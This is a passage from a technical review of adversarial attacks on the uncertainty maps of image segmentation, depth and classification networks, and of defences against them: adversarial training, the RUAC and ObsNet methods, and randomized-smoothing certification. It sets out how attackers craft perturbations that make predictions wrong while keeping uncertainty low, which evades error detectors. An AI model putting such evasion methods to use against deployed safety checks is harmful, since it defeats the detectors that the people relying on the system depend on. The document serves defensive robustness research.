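The general argument against relying on an uncertainty map under attack is short. Entropy, variance and a directly predicted σ all come from the network through differentiable calculations. An attacker with access to the model can therefore compute how the uncertainty at each pixel changes with the image, just as for the prediction. A joint attack then looks for a perturbation that maximises

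prediction error − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the relative importance of the two aims. A second network that predicts errors doesn't escape the argument, because its output also has a gradient.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this argument on ten methods for detecting adversarial images and defeated all of them. Dropout uncertainty was the hardest to defeat. Carlini and Wagner report that the dropout detector's original success rate was 96 per cent on MNIST, against two weaker attacks; Ledda and colleagues mistakenly attribute this figure to CIFAR-10. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, it caught 75 per cent of adversarial images on MNIST and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. When they first tried to fool the classifier and the detector together, the detector still caught 60 per cent.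 After they changed the attack's objective, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

An attacker can use a gradient to search for a perturbation, but the search may fail, and a suitable perturbation may not exist within the budget. On CIFAR-10, evading the dropout detector took about five times as much distortion as fooling the classifier alone, although people still could not see the change. Carlini and Wagner explain that the perturbation had to work whichever units dropout switched off, which made the task about as hard as attacking a network without access to it.

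An attacker has to change a pixel's scores more to make it wrong with low uncertainty than to make it wrong alone. Suppose a pixel has two possible classes, the correct class scores 2 higher than the wrong one, and the attacker can move this gap by at most 3. The wrong class can then end up 1 ahead, with a probability of 0.73. The pixel's entropy is still 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the uncertainty map marks it. To give the wrong class a probability of 0.98, the attacker would have to move the gap by 5.9, about three times the change needed to flip the class.

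Existing errors are easier to hide. If the wrong class is already 1 ahead, widening the gap by 3 puts it 4 ahead and lowers the entropy from 0.84 to 0.13. This is why an attack on uncertainty alone can succeed with a smaller perturbation than an ordinary attack, as Galil and El-Yaniv point out.

Attackers also need some knowledge of the model, though not necessarily its weights. Galil and El-Yaniv repeated their attack with access only to the target's predicted labels, using an ensemble of ten other ResNet-50 networks to compute the perturbations. The attack worked much better on a ResNet-50 than on EfficientNet-B0, which has a different design. With a budget of 1.3/255, the ResNet-50's AURC rose from 0.070 to 0.437, far worse than a random ranking, while EfficientNet-B0's rose from 0.069 to 0.185, slightly better than random.

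The attacker also doesn't need to know exactly how the system computes uncertainty. When the system used entropy averaged over dropout runs, Galil and El-Yaniv did more damage at the larger budgets by attacking the ordinary softmax output than by attacking that entropy. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) similarly reports that a small number of queries to a classifier can badly distort its confidence without changing the predicted labels.

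### Distances and other continuous outputs

Depth models have no class boundary, so an attack can move the predicted distance steadily away from the true distance without passing through a region of high uncertainty. The attacker still has to find a single perturbation that both changes the predicted distance and keeps the predicted standard deviation, σ, low.

The attacker may not even need to target the uncertainty. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed attacks that can move a Bayesian model's prediction, its uncertainty, or its whole predicted distribution towards a chosen target. Their simplest test is a linear model with two inputs and 700 training observations. Its predicted variance is

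variance = noise variance + uncertainty about the weights.

The noise variance is 1. With this much training data, the second term is only about 0.003 at an input of (1, 1). Moving the input by a distance of 0.5 in the most effective direction shifts the prediction by about 1.1, but the predicted standard deviation stays at 1.00. An attacker could barely lower the variance, because the noise term is fixed. The uncertainty in such a model is hard to manipulate, but it also can't be used to detect a manipulated prediction.

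In a depth network, the noise term usually also depends on the image, so an attacker can try to change it. Published attacks on depth models seem to target only the distance. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that projects patterns of light onto a real object and uses the results to improve the patterns. It made parts of objects disappear from the estimated scene. For a robot, it would matter a great deal whether σ rose where the object had vanished, and the attack could be extended to keep σ low there.

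### Whether adversarial training protects uncertainty

Adversarial training, the standard defence for a model's predictions, trains a network on images that are altered throughout training to fool it. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also protects uncertainty estimates. They attacked 23 adversarially trained classifiers to raise and lower their uncertainty, and measured the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the attacks could produce for an image.

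On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a maximum possible entropy of 2.30. This range excludes one model whose result the researchers consider unreliable, because its design can mislead gradient-based attacks. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the average span ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a maximum of 6.91. Attackers could still move the uncertainty considerably, but not over its whole range. The comparison included no normally trained networks, so it doesn't show how much of this resistance came from adversarial training.

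Ledda and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect some protection. In a two-class problem, suppose the true probability of a class is *z* and an attack can shift the predicted probability by β. At the ideal end point of adversarial training, the network predicts

*z* − β(2*z* − 1).

If *z* is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the prediction is 0.82, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. An overconfidence attack then has to lower the entropy further because it starts from a higher value. An underconfidence attack also becomes harder, because entropy is highest where the predicted class changes, and adversarial training makes that point harder to reach. The derivation assumes two classes and training that reaches its equilibrium, and Ledda and colleagues present it as a guide rather than a full theory.

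A model can have a narrow span without its uncertainty being useful. A model that gave every image the same entropy would have a span of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The CIFAR-10 model with the narrowest reliable span had confidence about 39 percentage points below its accuracy on clean images.

Another test in the 2024 study comes closer to measuring the ranking. The attack altered images from classes that the CIFAR-10 models had not learned, to make them look familiar. For five of the six models, the AUROC for recognising these images by their entropy fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which is worse than chance, although its accuracy under ordinary attack was similar to several others'.

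The protection may also depend on the attack budget. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked an EfficientNet-B0 trained partly on adversarial images. At a budget of 1.3/255, its AURC was about the same as the ordinary version's (0.570 and 0.553), but at 0.13/255 its AURC rose only to 0.145, against 0.292 for the ordinary version. This is a weak test of adversarial training as a defence, because their training method was designed mainly to improve accuracy on clean images.

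More recent results suggest that robust predictions do not always come with robust uncertainty. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many adversarial training methods for classifiers and found that several raised accuracy under attack but made the uncertainty worse at ranking errors. A possible explanation can be seen in the two-class pixel. Adversarial training limits how much an attack can change the gap between the class scores, so newly wrong predictions should stay close to the boundary and be visibly uncertain. But it also narrows the gaps on clean images, which makes right predictions more uncertain too, and the difference in uncertainty between right and wrong predictions may shrink.

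Sournac and colleagues propose including uncertainty in the training attack. Their network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. During training, they search for the perturbation that changes this distribution most and penalise the change. They report a better balance between accuracy and uncertainty ranking than earlier methods. In *Calibration Attacks*, however, Obadinma found that existing defences, and some designed specifically for attacks on confidence, still had significant limitations. Such tests can at best show that a defence withstands the attacks tried so far, whereas a mathematical guarantee would cover every perturbation within the size limit.

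All these tests of adversarial training used classifiers that give one uncertainty value per image. Nobody appears to have published a test that attacks the uncertainty map of an adversarially trained segmentation or depth model. The closest work is by Zhou and colleagues, whose recolouring and warping networks can learn to produce images on which SAM 2's per-pixel uncertainty no longer matches its errors. They use these networks only to train the model, not to test the finished model against an attacker who tries to keep its uncertainty low.

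## Training on adversarially altered images

Training a segmentation network to estimate its uncertainty requires examples of its errors. These are scarce in ordinary training, but an attack can produce more. Most adversarial training for segmentation aims only at accuracy. Song and colleagues, for example, trained networks on images altered by their EroSeg attack but measured only whether the predictions became more robust. Zhou and colleagues also train the uncertainty, in a modified SAM 2 called RUAC. In *Triggering Failures*, Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) leave the segmentation network unchanged and use attacked images to train a second network, ObsNet, to find the first network's mistakes.

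### RUAC's decoder

RUAC keeps SAM 2's image encoder frozen and changes the decoder. To draw a mask, the decoder multiplies a list of features at each pixel by a list of weights for that mask and adds up the products. In RUAC, the entries in both lists are random variables with Weibull distributions, which take no negative values. A Weibull distribution has a scale λ and a shape κ:

mean = λ Γ(1 + 1/κ);

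variance = λ² (Γ(1 + 2/κ) − Γ(1 + 1/κ)²).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With a scale of 1, a shape of 10 gives a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.11, while a shape of 1 gives 1 for both. A low shape therefore represents an uncertain feature. A small network predicts the shape at each pixel, so the uncertainty can be high along an object's edge and low inside it.

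The score for foreground over background then has a mean, *m*, and a variance, *v*. A standard approximation converts them into a foreground probability:

*p* = sigmoid(*m* / √(1 + π*v*/8)).

The uncertainty, *u*, is the entropy of *p* on a scale from 0 to 1. If *m* is 3, raising *v* from 0 to 8 lowers *p* from 0.95 to 0.81 and raises *u* from 0.28 to 0.69. Zhou and colleagues used this formula in training, but drew 20 random samples from the distributions to compute the reported scores.

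### Attackers that learn

The networks that recolour and warp the training images are trained alongside the decoder. Another network coordinates the recolouring of objects that overlap, lie close together or look alike, so that neighbouring objects do not appear to be lit inconsistently. The warping network subtracts the average displacement so that it cannot simply slide the whole image sideways.

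The decoder and attackers train together through a gradient reversal layer, which passes values forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. Each update therefore adjusts the decoder to lower the loss and the attackers to raise it.

RUAC's attackers use the encoder's features for the clean image to generate a single alteration, without refining it step by step as projected gradient descent does. This takes little compute (the whole training run took about six hours on eight graphics processors), but it is a weaker search than a determined attacker could run against the finished model.

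The training images come from MOSE, a collection of videos with crowded scenes. Training takes 20 passes through the data. The first four train segmentation only, the next two add the Bayesian part, and the remaining 14 include altered images.

### The calibration loss

Besides the segmentation loss, RUAC has a calibration loss that compares uncertainty with error at each pixel. If *e* is the difference between the predicted and reference masks, which is 1 at a completely wrong pixel and 0 at a right one, the loss is

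*e* exp(−*ū*) + *ē* exp(−*u*) + (1 − *e*) exp(*ū*) + (1 − *ē*) exp(*u*).

The optimiser treats barred values as constants (a stop-gradient), so the terms with *ū* can change only the error, and the terms with *ē* can change only the uncertainty.

For a group of pixels that the network cannot tell apart, with an expected error of *q*, the terms that train the uncertainty average

*q* exp(−*u*) + (1 − *q*) exp(*u*).

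The derivative with respect to *u* is −*q* exp(−*u*) + (1 − *q*) exp(*u*), which is zero when exp(2*u*) = *q*/(1 − *q*). Since *u* cannot be negative, the best value is

best *u* = max(0, ½ ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))),

up to the maximum of 1, which it reaches when *q* is about 0.88. The table compares it with the entropy that a model would report if its probabilities were accurate. Above an expected error of 0.5, such a model would switch to the other class, so the comparison stops there.

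| Expected error, *q* | Best *u* under the calibration loss | Entropy of an accurate probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | |
| 0.88 | 1 | |

The best *u* is zero both for pixels that are wrong 5 per cent of the time and for pixels that are wrong 45 per cent of the time, so it does not rank one above the other and is not a calibrated probability of error. If the model always picked the more likely class from accurate probabilities, no group of pixels would have an expected error above 0.5, and the best uncertainty map under this loss would be zero everywhere.

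The loss makes more sense on altered images, where an attack can make a whole region wrong more often than right, and the loss then raises the uncertainty there. The segmentation loss still largely determines how uncertain the decoder is at ambiguous pixels, because this loss has a weight of only 0.02 (0.2 × 0.1) in the total. Like the AvU loss, it penalises false alarms most heavily. The push to lower *u* at a correct pixel with full uncertainty is 2.7 times as strong as the push to raise *u* at a wrong pixel with none.

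The paper is unclear about whether this loss trains the decoder. In the main text, Zhou and colleagues state that they do not directly supervise the segmentation model with a calibration loss, and that the loss serves only to train the attackers. But the full training objective includes it among the terms the decoder minimises, and the printed algorithm updates everything using a total loss that includes it. Appendix C.4 also describes the gradient that "trains the Bayesian decoder" to raise *u* at wrong pixels and lower it at right ones. If the appendix is correct, RUAC learns from labelled errors much as the networks trained with the AvU loss do, and some of its improvement may not come from the attacks.

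The terms that act through the error have a derivative with respect to *e* of exp(−*u*) − exp(*u*), which is never positive. An attacker can therefore raise the loss through these terms only by reducing the error, which means making uncertain pixels right. Zhou and colleagues say the same terms also find confident mistakes, but in the printed formula other parts of the objective do this. The attackers create mistakes by raising the segmentation loss and hide them through the terms in *u*, which reward low uncertainty at wrong pixels and high uncertainty at right ones. RUAC's training therefore includes a form of uncertainty-targeting attack.

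*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that ordinary adversarial training corrects overconfidence but neglects underconfidence, because its examples are mostly confident mistakes. The paper proposes adding images altered by an "inverse" attack to an image classifier's training set. This attack searches for small changes that lower the classifier's confidence but leave its prediction correct. RUAC's loss addresses both overconfidence and underconfidence for each pixel.

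### Results on 23 unseen datasets

Zhou and colleagues tested RUAC on 23 datasets that it had not been trained on, including street scenes, X-ray scans of luggage, paintings and microscope images. Each object came with three clicks as a prompt. They mainly compared RUAC with the same Bayesian decoder trained without altered images. Other versions of the decoder were trained on images altered by random noise, projected gradient descent, a patch attack or an image generator. Still others were trained with altered feature statistics (MixStyle and DSU). Segmentation quality is the average of two scores, one for overlap and one for the accuracy of the outline.

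| Training alteration | Segmentation quality | PAvPU | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 55.4 | 0.102 | 0.123 |
| Random noise | 80.8 | 52.2 | 0.112 | 0.126 |
| Projected gradient descent | 79.9 | 52.9 | 0.115 | 0.130 |
| Patch attack | 80.6 | 56.3 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| MixStyle | 80.4 | 55.5 | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| DSU | 80.4 | 58.0 | 0.097 | 0.125 |
| Image generator, general prompts | 79.3 | 55.1 | 0.101 | 0.136 |
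| Image generator, targeted prompts | 78.2 | 48.9 | 0.111 | 0.172 |
| RUAC | 81.6 | 63.7 | 0.092 | 0.117 |

RUAC has the best score in every column. In the printed scores, PAvPU rose on 21 of the 23 datasets, although Zhou and colleagues count 19. The largest gain was on NDD20, a set of dolphin photographs, where it rose from 29.5 to 60.3. The chance level of PAvPU depends on accuracy and on how many pixels count as certain.

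On familiar MOSE images, however, PAvPU fell from 86.9 to 81.6. By this measure, the plain decoder might be better for images that resemble the training data.

The version trained with projected gradient descent, the closest to standard adversarial training, was worse than the plain decoder on all three uncertainty scores. The version trained with random noise was also worse on all three, so the harm may come from pixel noise in general rather than from choosing the noise adversarially. Zhou and colleagues argue that pixel noise does not resemble realistic changes between datasets and that networks easily learn to filter it out. They do not give the perturbation budget or say whether the versions trained with other alterations also used the calibration loss, so it is hard to tell how much of RUAC's advantage comes from its choice of attack.

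The improvements in AURC and ECE are small, and RUAC's better segmentation accounts for part of them. Zhou and colleagues compared the two decoders dataset by dataset and found all three improvements statistically significant, with *p*-values of 0.0006 for AURC, 0.002 for PAvPU and 0.037 for ECE. These tests measure how consistent the improvements are across datasets, but not how much the results vary between training runs. In the study of RUAC's settings, two entries for the same default configuration differ in AURC by 0.004 (0.111 and 0.107), while the reported improvement is 0.010. Zhou and colleagues dismiss a difference of 0.003 in ECE as noise between runs, and the reported improvement is 0.006.

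RUAC's average pixel AUROC was 0.81, clearly better than chance, and its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.59 with its errors. But Zhou and colleagues give neither figure for the plain decoder, so they provide no evidence that training on altered images improved the ranking of pixels. They do compare the two on an AUROC for whole masks, but the scores, 0.971 and 0.966, did not differ significantly.

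They also tried using the uncertainty map to clean up the masks. A simple filter deleted separate fragments if their average uncertainty was high, but always kept the largest piece. With RUAC's map, segmentation quality rose by 0.09 points on average and improved on 17 of the 23 datasets. With the plain decoder's map, it fell by 0.28 points on average and got worse on 14. Both changes are tiny, but the test is useful because it measures what happens when someone acts on the map.

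### What the ablations leave open

Zhou and colleagues removed two parts of the training objective in turn. Removing the altered images turns RUAC into the plain decoder in the table. Removing the KL term, which penalises the Weibull distributions for moving away from a fixed prior, lowered PAvPU only from 63.7 to 62.4 and very slightly improved AURC and ECE.

They did not try removing only the calibration loss or applying it to unaltered images. Either experiment would have shown whether the improvement comes from the attacks or from training directly on labelled errors. They tested the recolouring and warping attacks separately, which gave segmentation scores of 80.7 and 80.4, against 81.6 for both together. But they report only segmentation quality for these versions, so it isn't clear which attack improved the uncertainty estimates.

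The length of training mattered more than the attacks did. To save computation, Zhou and colleagues tested different RUAC settings with eight passes through the data instead of 20. With the default settings, PAvPU was then about 43 and ECE about 0.18, much worse than the plain decoder after 20 passes. Changing the weight of the altered images from 0.1 to 3.2 moved PAvPU only between 41.3 and 43.3, with no clear trend. They take this as evidence that RUAC does not depend on careful tuning. It could also mean that the altered images have little effect in such short training. Training a plain decoder for eight passes would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

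### The flat-minima argument

Zhou and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for why altered images should bring uncertainty into line with error:

1. Adversarial training leads a network to a flat minimum, where small changes to its weights barely raise the loss.
2. In a flat minimum, Bayesian training can spread the weights more widely without fitting the data much worse.
3. A wider spread of weights increases the variance, *v*, of the score at a pixel.
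4. A higher variance increases the entropy, *u*.

They prove only the last step, which follows from the formula for *p* if the mean score, *m*, stays the same. They describe the rest as informal, and it has several gaps. The attacks change the image, whereas a flat minimum concerns changes to the weights, and the argument assumes that robustness to one brings robustness to the other. When calculating the spread, they treat the weights as Gaussian, but RUAC's random variables follow Weibull distributions whose parameters the network computes separately for each image.

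The experiments also count against the second step. In this argument, the KL term widens the distributions by pulling them towards a broad prior, so removing it should have removed much of the benefit, but it hardly changed the scores. The list of settings gives the KL term a weight of 0.05 in one place and 10⁻¹¹ in another. If the two are multiplied together, the term had practically no weight in any experiment.

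Even if every step of the argument held, it would show only that uncertainty rises. To identify wrong pixels, uncertainty must rise more at them than at correct ones. If all pixels have the same *v*, their order by uncertainty depends only on how close each mean score is to zero. Raising *v* equally everywhere makes every pixel more uncertain but doesn't change this order, so the pixel AUROC stays the same.

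### "Even under adversarial perturbations"

Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that RUAC's uncertainty highlights wrong pixels "even under adversarial perturbations", but none of the evaluations they report tests this. The main results, the mask-cleaning experiment and the comparisons of settings and sample counts all use the unseen datasets, which differ from MOSE through natural shifts. PAvPU on MOSE is also measured on unaltered images, and the examples on their project page are natural images too. In the model card for the released weights, *RUAC for SAM 2.1 Hiera Base Plus*, Zhou lists the same 23 datasets and advises users to evaluate the model before any safety-critical use.

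As a basic test, Zhou and colleagues could easily have run the existing attackers on images held out from training and measured the pixel AUROC with and without adversarial training. A harder test would search for the worst perturbation of each image against the finished model, using an objective that also rewards low uncertainty at wrong pixels. Attacks designed for SAM 2 are also available, such as the one in *Vanish into Thin Air*, which uses a universal perturbation meant to work whatever prompt the user gives.

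The results on natural images may not carry over to adversarial attacks. RUAC's attackers recolour and warp images, while many attacks add pixel noise. The encoder stays frozen, so training doesn't change how it responds to noise, and the decoder receives only the features that the noise has altered.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation for RUAC's success concerns natural shifts. They measured how the average value of each of the decoder's 32 feature channels changes between MOSE and the unseen datasets, and compared this with the change that each training alteration causes. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.81 for RUAC and about zero for random noise. DSU and MixStyle matched the natural shifts as well as RUAC did, but their changes were only about a tenth as large. This plausibly explains why recolouring and warping prepare the decoder for new datasets, but an attacker can push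 the features in any direction the model handles badly. The analysis also leaves out projected gradient descent, so it can't explain why training on that attack made the uncertainty worse.

### ObsNet

Besnier and colleagues tested ObsNet, an older design, on attacked images. They wanted to detect objects of unknown classes in street scenes, such as an animal on a road. They added an observer instead of retraining the segmentation network on attacked images because, they argue, such training lowers accuracy, leaves many weaknesses in place, and rules out using an existing network as it is.

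The observer has much the same architecture as the segmentation network and starts from a copy of its weights. It receives the image together with the segmentation network's internal features, and outputs the probability that the predicted class at each pixel is wrong. It learns this by binary cross-entropy:

loss = −ln(output) at a wrong pixel; −ln(1 − output) at a right one.

For a group of pixels with an expected error of *q*, this loss is lowest when the output equals *q*. Besnier and colleagues count errors two or three times as heavily because they are rare. With a weight of 2, the best output is 2*q*/(1 + *q*), which is 0.10 when *q* is 0.05 and 0.62 when *q* is 0.45. These outputs are no longer calibrated probabilities, but they still rank the pixels correctly by expected error, which RUAC's calibration loss does not do when the expected error is below 0.5.

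Besnier and colleagues attack a random shape within each training image to make the segmentation network produce more errors. The attack is one step of the fast gradient sign method, applied only to the pixels inside the shape, which is meant to imitate an unknown object. The observer then learns to predict where the network goes wrong on the altered image.

The shape of the attacked area affected the observer's performance. In the supplement to *Triggering Failures*, Besnier and colleagues compare versions of the observer on CamVid road scenes with animals pasted in. The table gives the AUROC and the share of target pixels that the observer misses when its threshold lets through 95 per cent of the other pixels.

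| Training images | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.891 | 54% |
| Attack on every pixel | 0.895 | 53% |
| Attack on scattered pixels | 0.892 | 61% |
| Attack on a square | 0.901 | 47% |
| Attack on a random shape | 0.909 | 45% |

Training the observer on images attacked at every pixel, as in ordinary adversarial training, hardly helped. A likely reason is that the observer can then learn to flag the whole image. A local attack leaves both right and wrong regions in the same image, so the observer has to learn where the errors are.

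The observer depended heavily on the segmentation network's internal features. When it was trained without attacks, removing these features reduced its AUROC from 0.891 to 0.744, while removing the image reduced it only to 0.882. The features help the observer detect ordinary errors, but an attack on the segmentation network distorts them.

Besnier and colleagues then attacked one square patch of each CamVid test image and measured how well several methods found the wrong pixels. They reported pixel AUROC, which is rarely published for attacked images. The table compares these results with those for the same methods on clean images. The last two columns show the share of wrong pixels missed at a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of right ones.

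| Method | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | Missed, clean | Missed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.844 | 0.825 | 62% | 68% |
| Ensemble | 0.881 | 0.864 | 55% | 64% |
| ConfidNet | 0.886 | 0.868 | 52% | 58% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.885 | 53% | 53% |
| ObsNet | 0.903 | 0.914 | 48% | 42% |

ObsNet is the only method in the table that did better on attacked images than on clean ones. ConfidNet also predicts errors with a second network, but it was not trained on attacked images, and it did worse on them than on clean ones. This suggests that training on attacks helps, although the two networks differ in other ways.

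The averages probably understate the difference between the methods on errors caused by the attack, because they also include pixels that were wrong before it. Besnier and colleagues do not report what share of the wrong pixels came from the attack. If it was a fifth, and the ranking of the other pixels did not change, the AUROC on the new errors alone would be about 0.96 for ObsNet and about 0.75 for softmax confidence.

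The test was mild. The attack took a single step, covered only a patch, and was almost the same as the one used to train ObsNet. ObsNet may partly have learned to recognise the texture this kind of attack leaves, and recolouring or warping would leave a different one. Its better results on pasted animals, which carry no such texture, show that it also learned something more general. The attack also did not try to fool ObsNet, although an attacker could follow the gradient of its output, as with any other uncertainty value. Besnier and colleagues present the result as a side observation and note that they did not set out to study adversarial robustness.

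The benefit of local attacks also seems to depend on the network and the dataset. With DeepLabv3+ on BDD Anomaly, another set of street scenes, ObsNet's AUROC for unknown objects was 0.830, only slightly above softmax confidence at 0.814. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) later retested ObsNet on two benchmarks with unknown objects. Local attacks raised its main detection score from 95.0 to 95.4 on one and from 87.7 to 88.2 on the other. Training the observer on artificially generated outliers raised the scores further, to 96.3 and 96.9. Attacks are therefore a convenient source of errors for learning to find unknown objects, but not the best one. The comparison did not include attacked images, where training on attacks has the more obvious advantage.

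### Attacking the weights instead of the image

An adversarial search can also produce an uncertainty map without altering any images. For each test image, Jebril and colleagues adjust a trained network's weights to move its mask towards a chosen alternative, while a penalty keeps the network accurate on the training data. Pixels that change easily count as uncertain. The best alternatives were slightly enlarged or shrunken versions of the network's own mask. On retinal images, the resulting uncertainty maps had a correlation of 0.70 with the disagreement between seven annotators, compared with about 0.55 when the alternatives were masks from other patients or masks of a single class.

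With a longer search, the correlation reached 0.79 on the retinal images, compared with 0.59 for test-time augmentation. On prostate scans the two were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.57. But predicting annotator disagreement is different from predicting model error. Enlarging or shrinking a mask changes it only at the outline, where experts tend to disagree, so the method may reveal little about an object that an attack has removed from the mask entirely. Jebril and colleagues did not test it on attacked images.

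## Mathematical guarantees for attacked pixels

ObsNet marked wrong pixels well under one mild attack, but only a mathematical guarantee can rule out failure under every attack of a given size. For segmentation, certification limits how an attack can change the predicted labels, while conformal methods limit how often the output is wrong on average.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing replaces a network's prediction with a vote over noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues used it in 2019 to certify large image classifiers, and Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted it to segmentation. Their method, SegCertify, has five steps:

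1. Make 10 copies of the image, add separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and segment them. The most frequent class at each pixel becomes its candidate.
2. Segment at least 100 new noisy copies and count the candidate's votes at each pixel. The first copies can't serve again, because they would favour the candidates they produced.
3. Test whether the candidate's true share of the vote, over all possible noise, exceeds a threshold τ.
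4. Make the tests stricter to allow for the number of pixels, so that the chance of even one false pass in the image is at most 0.1 per cent.
5. Output the candidate where the test passes, and abstain everywhere else.

The fourth step, correcting for the number of pixels tested, considerably increases the votes each pixel needs. With τ = 0.75 and 100 copies, a test of one pixel at the 0.1 per cent level needs 89 votes. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, and the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.1 per cent equally among them, raises the requirement to 98. Fischer and colleagues prefer the Holm correction, which starts with the clearest pixels and relaxes the level as more of them pass. Once 90 per cent have passed, 97 votes are enough.

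The guarantee comes from a limit on how fast the vote can change. If an attack moves the image by a distance *r*, a class with a true vote share of *p* keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share above τ therefore stays above one half for any distance less than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0.674 and the certified radius *R* is about 0.17.

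This radius is a Euclidean norm over the whole image, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach it by changing one value by 43 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Spread evenly over the 6.3 million colour values of a Cityscapes image, the same radius allows each value to change by less than 0.02 levels. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a norm of 79, more than 450 times the radius. Even 0.25/255, the budget with which TsallisPGD nearly destroyed an ordinary network's accuracy, gives a norm of 2.5 at that image size. The certificate does not cover perturbations this large.

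A higher τ gives a larger radius but requires more copies. With 300 copies and τ = 0.95, even a unanimous vote isn't strong enough evidence to certify a pixel in an image of two million. Fischer and colleagues found that, with 300 copies on Cityscapes, accuracy declined gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed.

### What certification proves about a wrong pixel

The certificate proves that the majority label stays the same within the radius, but not that the label is right. If the model labels a road pixel as pavement in nearly all the noisy copies, SegCertify certifies pavement, and nothing flags the error.

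With at least 99.9 per cent probability, SegCertify abstains on every pixel where an attack within the radius made the majority label wrong. The user has only the attacked image, but the clean image lies within the same radius of it, so any label that SegCertify certifies on the attacked image is also the majority label on the clean one. The certified errors that remain are therefore pixels that the smoothed model already got wrong on the clean image.

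An attacker can still cause false alarms, and could make the model abstain at many pixels it would otherwise label correctly. A true vote share of 0.76 can fall to 0.51 at the edge of the radius, which is still a majority but below τ, so the model abstains. Fischer and colleagues state in their theorem that the output itself stays the same, but their proof supports this only for the majority label.

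The table gives their results on 100 images from each of two datasets, at full size with τ = 0.75 and 100 copies. Pascal Context contains everyday photographs with 59 classes. Subtracting the percentages of correct and abstained pixels from 100% gives roughly the share that SegCertify certified with a wrong label. The result is approximate because some abstentions fall on unused classes that probably don't count towards accuracy.

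| σ | Radius | Cityscapes: right / abstained / remainder | Pascal Context: right / abstained / remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% / 11% / 1% | 55% / 22% / 23% |
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 78% / 20% / 2% | 46% / 34% / 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% / 40% / 26% | 17% / 41% / 42% |

On Cityscapes with moderate noise, the abstentions cover most of the errors. On Pascal Context, the number of pixels certified with the wrong class is about equal to the number of abstentions. Heavy noise appears to make the network predict the same wrong class across noisy copies, and abstention cannot reveal such errors.

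An uncertified network labelled 97 per cent of Cityscapes pixels and 77 per cent of Pascal Context pixels correctly, so certification reduces accuracy. It is also slower, taking about 93 seconds for a Cityscapes image instead of half a second. Shrinking the image to half its width and height before segmentation helps with heavy noise, because it averages some of the noise away. At σ = 0.50 on Cityscapes, this raised the share of correctly labelled pixels from 34 to 86 per cent and cut abstentions from 40 to 10 per cent.

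### Where the abstentions lie

In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) measured on the same images how often SegCertify and their own method, AdaptiveCertify, abstain at object boundaries and elsewhere. Each pair in the table lists SegCertify first.

| Dataset | All pixels | Boundary | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% / 5.2% | 19.3% / 13.7% | 5.1% / 3.7% |
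| ACDC, bad weather | 21.8% / 16.4% | 35.0% / 25.0% | 20.2% / 15.4% |
| PASCAL-Context | 20.6% / 16.1% | 26.8% / 22.2% | 20.0% / 15.5% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 21.7% / 14.2% | 26.4% / 19.3% | 20.5% / 12.9% |

Abstention is more common at boundaries, but the SegCertify rates imply that boundary pixels account for only about 40 per cent of its abstentions on Cityscapes and less than a fifth on ACDC. The abstentions therefore have some chance of covering a whole misclassified object, unlike a map that marks only edges.

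AdaptiveCertify abstains less than SegCertify because it can certify a broader label. If a pixel's label switches between car and truck, SegCertify may abstain, while AdaptiveCertify can certify "vehicle". AdaptiveCertify first measures the gap between the two most probable classes on a few noisy copies of the image, and chooses a broader label when the gap is smaller. It then counts votes on separate noisy copies, so the choice of label does not bias the test.

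Broader labels carry less information, so Anani and colleagues give them less credit in their score. With 19 classes, a correct specific label scores 1, while a correct label that covers four classes scores (ln 19 − ln 4)/ln 19, or 0.53. The gain on this score is small, from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.52 to 0.54 on COCO-Stuff-10K. Broader labels can still be useful, since a driver-assistance system may need to know only that something is a vehicle.

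### Certificates without sampling

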